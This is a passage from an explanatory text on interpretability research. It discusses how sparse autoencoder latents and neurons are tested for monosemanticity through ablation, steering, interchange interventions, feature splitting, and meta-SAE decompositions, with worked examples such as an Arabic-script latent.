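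When two models' vectors differ in length, their autoencoders can't have both the same number of latents and the same ratio of latents to vector entries. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents has about 21 per entry for a 768-entry vector, but only 4 per entry for a 4,096-entry vector. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds both for equal numbers of latents and for equal ratios. Each model also needs several autoencoders, because separate training runs can find different latents. Zhang and Wang cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which runs with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents.

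Each model needs its own baselines as well, such as scores with shuffled labels and scores for a randomised copy of the model. Alongside any average, the researcher should report

- the distribution of scores, with both the plain and the activation-weighted average;
- the number of dimensions scored, how many were excluded, and the rule for excluding them;
- the activation threshold, the number of active dimensions per input and the reconstruction error;
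- the variation between samples of dimensions and between training runs.

These conditions are enough for a claim about two particular models. A claim that larger models are more or less monosemantic also needs several models of each size, since two models may differ in their training data or architecture as well as in size.

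## Causal and decomposition tests

Suppose a latent activates on contracts and on nothing else. The model might use it to predict legal vocabulary, to keep a formal tone, for both, or for neither, and the activating texts would be the same in each case. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that observation establishes only associations, and causal readings of a model's internals often go further than the evidence. To learn what a dimension does, a researcher has to change its value and see what happens to the output.

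### Three interventions

Let z be a latent's value on a token, d its direction, a the model's activation vector, and F everything the model computes afterwards. The output of F is a list of *logits*, one score for each possible next token, which the model converts into probabilities. The latent contributes zd to the reconstruction, so a researcher can change its value and leave the rest of a alone:

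F(a) becomes F(a + (new value − z)d)

*Ablation* sets a latent's value to zero. *Activation at a chosen value*, also called pinning or steering, sets it to a number the researcher picks. An *interchange* sets it to the value the latent had on a different text. With a neuron, the researcher just overwrites the value.

For latent 212, the invented latent that activates on contracts and recipes, the results might look like this:

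| Intervention | If its only role is to predict legal wording | If it also has a role in recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | predictions get worse in contracts and hardly change in recipes | predictions get worse in both |
| Activation at a value of 9 | neutral text continues in legal language | some continuations turn into cooking instructions |
| Interchange between a contract and a poem | the contract loses legal wording and the poem gains it | the poem may also gain cooking instructions |

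Ablating the latent in recipes is as important as ablating it in contracts, because a researcher who tested only contracts would get the expected result in both columns and could wrongly conclude that the latent has a single role.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives an early example of ablation. One latent activated mostly on apostrophes, and ablating it lowered the logit of "s" more than any other token's. Two other latents also activated on apostrophes, but in expressions such as "we'll" and "don't". Someone who looked only at the tokens might have given all three the same label. The ablation suggests that the first has a narrower role, roughly predicting the "s" in "it's". But ablating it also lowered about 12,000 other logits, most of them presumably by very little, so calling this a single role requires deciding which effects are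 too small to count.

Interventions also need controls, because almost any disturbance changes a model's output somehow. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations of its answers depend on what caused those answers. Its standard is useful for latents too. It requires a substitution to move the output in the predicted way, and an uninformative change made by the same procedure not to. For a latent, the control could be a random direction of the same length or another latent's direction. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one autoencoder for four language models, activated the same latent in each and compared the 30 tokens that the latent promoted most. As a control, it made the same comparison with mismatched latents and found an overlap of 0.00.

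### The Arabic-script latent

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues combined several of these tests to study latent 3450 of a 4,096-latent autoencoder they had trained on their one-layer transformer. The latent activates on text in Arabic script, including Persian and Urdu.

To test this, they needed an automatic way to recognise such text. They scored each string s by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

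log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

By this standard, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. If Arabic script counts as one class, the semantic-consistency score at a threshold of zero is therefore 0.81. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens with the weakest activations and 98% of those with activations above 5.

Latent 3450 doesn't detect all Arabic script. In a sample of texts, it missed five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another Arabic latent activated on each one. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, latent 3450 typically activates only on the last. Over about 40 million tokens, its activations had a 0.74 correlation with the automatic test for Arabic script.

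The autoencoder's training didn't involve the later layers, so the latent's effects are a partly independent check. If the autoencoder had learned an Arabic latent merely because Arabic text is unusual, we would have no particular reason to expect the latent to promote Arabic tokens.

The latent did promote Arabic tokens. When Bricken and colleagues set it to zero, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, both where the latent had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active. Only predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts improved. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. The continuations fitted the Arabic interpretation.

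No single neuron matches the latent. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one example. The neuron most correlated with the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, so a researcher examining neurons one at a time would probably have missed it.

In a second model with different starting weights, another autoencoder produced a very similar latent. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. Both clearly promoted Arabic tokens, and Bricken and colleagues attribute the low figure to small, essentially random effects on the many other tokens.

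This is much better evidence than a set of coherent examples, because the activating texts and the effects on the output point to the same concept. However, Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose latents whose contexts are easy to define, so the result shows that such latents exist but not that they are typical. Interventions are also easier to interpret in their one-layer model than in a deep model, because a latent's effect on the logits is nearly proportional to its value.

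### Testing descriptions by interchange

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues distinguish the concepts a neuron *encodes* from the concepts the model *uses* it for. They test GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons on both counts.

The encoding test used 300 neurons whose descriptions had explanation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the test phrases that fitted its description, and only 50% of the phrases that activated it fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on a sentence about a Wednesday music class but not on "Thursday" in another sentence, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this high-scoring group, the explanation score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the encoding test, so it didn't help identify the better descriptions.

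Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether a model uses the information in a neuron. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They run the model on that prompt but give a neuron the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. They measure the share of such prompt pairs in which the output changes as predicted.

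They applied it to groups of neurons with descriptions that mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, which covered about 80,000 neurons. The tasks included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. They compared three ways of choosing which neurons to change:

- by GPT-4's descriptions;
- at random;
- by how strongly the neurons activated on the relevant words and how weakly on others.

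Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and somewhat better on numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this method accounted for 80% of the effect. Activations can therefore be a good guide to causal effects if they come from inputs relevant to the task, but the descriptions lacked that information.

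Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron redirected the output as predicted. This is a good reason not to rely on a single neuron's description when editing a model, but it is weaker evidence about how many meanings the neuron has. A monosemantic neuron that detects years in general could fail the test because it has the same value on 2000 and on 2023, so swapping the values changes nothing. If several hundred neurons together represent the year, changing one may not change the answer, because the others keep their values for 2023. Measuring small shifts in the logits, instead of requiring a different answer, would help when many neurons represent the year, but not when the swapped values are equal.

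### Two latents with nearly the same effect

The two determiner latents that Zhang and Wang found in Pythia-160M, one for "the" and one for possessives, rarely activate together but have nearly the same effect on the output. The weights that determine when they activate have a cosine similarity of 0.21, while the directions they add have a cosine similarity of 0.74.

In 18 prompts, Zhang and Wang added each direction, at equal strength, to positions where neither latent was active. They measured the effect on the logit of "aim", a token chosen in advance. One direction raised it by 0.56 on average and the other by 0.61. The resulting changes in the output were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.943.

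Each criterion for monosemanticity gives a different view of this pair:

| Criterion | What the result implies |
|---|---|
| Coherent inputs | both latents pass in the sample, for different grammatical categories |
| Concept detection | undecided, because the test didn't measure how many articles or possessives each one misses |
| Short description | each has a good one, but together they suggest a difference that the effects hardly show |
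| Single causal role | both may pass, with the same role |
| No useful split | both may pass, but merging them might give a better explanation |

So the pair doesn't show that either latent is polysemantic. But someone who ablated only the latent for "the" could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the function entirely, when the other latent still performs it after "their".

Zhang and Wang call this pattern *feature sharding*. Several latents add nearly the same direction, each only in its own contexts. In their hypothetical example, an autoencoder has one latent for colour in text with gendered language, another for colour in a certain grammatical position, and so on, but none for colour in general. Only one is active at a time, so the autoencoder looks sparse, and every latent gets used. Unlike absorption, sharding leaves no general latent. The 21.5% of pairs with similar directions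 but largely separate activations fit this pattern. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly at positions where the other was too, which is compatible with absorption.

Whether the two determiner latents count as causally similar depends on the intervention. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define causal similarity by ablation. They remove each latent's contribution wherever it naturally occurs and compare the resulting changes in the output over all texts. If the later layers respond linearly and in the same way on every token, the similarity has a simple form:

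causal similarity = co-activation × cosine between the directions' effects

Co-activation is E[z₁z₂] / √(E[z₁²] E[z₂²]), where z₁ and z₂ are the two latents' values and E is the average over tokens. It is 1 if the values are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. The determiner latents have 316 and 57 activations, seven of them shared. If both latents have the same value whenever they are active, their co-activation is roughly 7/√(316 × 57), or 0.05. Even with an effect similarity of 0.943, the ablation measure would then be about 0.05.

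Adding the directions in the same place tests whether they would have the same effect there, while ablation tests whether the latents affect the same predictions in ordinary text. The first test seems more relevant to deciding whether two latents carry one variable, but it puts directions where they don't normally occur, and the result here comes from one pair and 18 prompts.

### Larger autoencoders split latents

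Some splits reveal differences that the model uses. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents it had three, and with 16,384 many more. Of the three, one mostly activated on letters and one on digits. These two promoted nearly the same tokens, except that the digit latent promoted further digits much less. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is rarely followed by another. Treating base64 as one concept would hide this difference.

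A latent for "the" in mathematical writing split similarly. The general latent promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier". In the determiner pair, the measured effect changed little when the contexts were divided. Comparing effects this way helps define what it means to require that a monosemantic dimension have no useful split.

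Bricken and colleagues conjectured that splitting would end with an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited autoencoder would find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether autoencoders find a unique and complete set of *atomic* units, meaning units that can't be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a smaller autoencoder is complete by moving latents into it from a larger one, a method called stitching. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, it supplies something that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If the error rises, the latent probably duplicates something already there and has to replace the old latents instead of joining them. Trying every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 small, the paper classes a latent as new if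 its direction has a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder.

By this rule, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent autoencoder were new compared with the 768-latent one. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smaller autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller autoencoder's squared error was 2.70 where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, compared with 2.23 and 2.52 for the larger one. The smaller autoencoder had therefore missed some information entirely, in addition to grouping concepts too broadly.

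Other latents in the larger autoencoders each resembled several latents in the smaller ones. This suggested that each was a combination, such as a single latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty favours such combinations for the same reason it favours absorption.

### Latents made of other latents

To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's directions, which they call a meta-SAE. It rewrites each direction as a sum of a few others:

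dᵢ ≈ b + u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + … + uₖmₖ

Here dᵢ is the direction of one latent, b is an offset, the m's are the directions of the *meta-latents*, and most of the u's are zero. The meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 directions of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent.

A latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby divided into meta-latents for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R, and others. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included a less obvious one for Californian cities.

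To evaluate such decompositions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers were random latents, so one good clue, such as "scientists", would often be enough to identify the right one. The test shows that the parts are related to the latent, but it doesn't show that they are complete or that each is correct.

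The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the rest may be noise, but some may be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists. Still, the parts are not just artifacts of the second autoencoder, because the meta-latents resembled latents from ordinary autoencoders of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest latent direction from those autoencoders and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

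The model may not use those parts separately. Two latents can share a component just because they promote some of the same words. Einstein and Newton, for example, should both make "physics" more likely, but that doesn't mean the model builds Einstein out of a scientist and a celebrity. To test this, a researcher could remove one component from the Einstein direction and check whether the output loses only what that component should supply, such as references to Germany. Chanin and colleagues did a similar test by removing the first-letter component from the latent for "short", and in that case the component did matter.

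If the Einstein latent activated only on mentions of Einstein, it would have a perfect semantic-consistency score, but no number of activating texts would show that its direction has parts.

### How far to split

The usual reply to these results is that a latent only has to be indivisible at a chosen level of detail, as in the definition from *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*. The Einstein latent is a natural unit in a study of how a model recalls facts about people, but it needs to be divided in a study of why the model associates certain people with Germany.

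This answers the objection that the Einstein latent can't be monosemantic because it has parts. But a researcher who could choose the level after seeing the results could defend almost any latent. Researchers therefore have to fix the level in advance, along with what would count as a better explanation, such as one that more accurately predicts what an ablation will do.

Making this reply also means accepting much of what Leask and colleagues argue. If the right division depends on the purpose, no single size of autoencoder gives the correct list of concepts, so they recommend trying several sizes for each task. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they studied two small language models and no very large autoencoders.

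### Problems with changing a model's values

An intervention can create an activation vector that the model never produces on its own. Latent 212 never exceeded 9.4 in the sample of its activations. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(z − 10), where z is the latent's value. The neuron is inactive on ordinary text, but if a researcher sets the latent to 15, the neuron has a value of 5 and may change the output. Any such change would be an effect that the latent doesn't have in practice.

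Keeping a latent's value within its observed range, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic latent, helps but doesn't remove the problem. That latent normally reaches its highest value in Arabic text, when other Arabic latents are also active, and not in a list of English numerals. Interchange has the same weakness, since it may put a natural value in a context where that value wouldn't normally occur. Even a value of zero can be unnatural if the rest of the vector indicates Arabic.

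Using several values makes such artefacts easier to notice, because an effect that grows steadily from small changes upwards is less likely to come from an extreme value. *SharedSAE* varied the strength of 12 latents and also assessed how coherent the resulting text was. The coherence check is useful because a latent can promote legal words while also breaking the model's sentences. Formulas that assume small changes, such as Suvorikova and colleagues' equation for causal similarity, may not hold when a deep model responds non-linearly to the removal of a large activation.

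An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret. If two latents duplicate each other and later layers need only one, removing just one will change nothing, even though the model depends on having at least one of them. Removing both would reveal this, but with thousands of latents nobody can test every combination.

The hardest claim to establish is that a latent has only one role. Each experiment covers only some prompts and outputs, and the determiner experiment fixed one target token in advance. A latent might promote legal words in contracts and help track who is speaking in a novel, and a researcher who tested only contracts would miss the second role. Measuring the whole output on varied text would reduce this risk. So would ablating the latent where it is weakly active as well as where it is strongly active, since latent 212 was weakly active on recipes.
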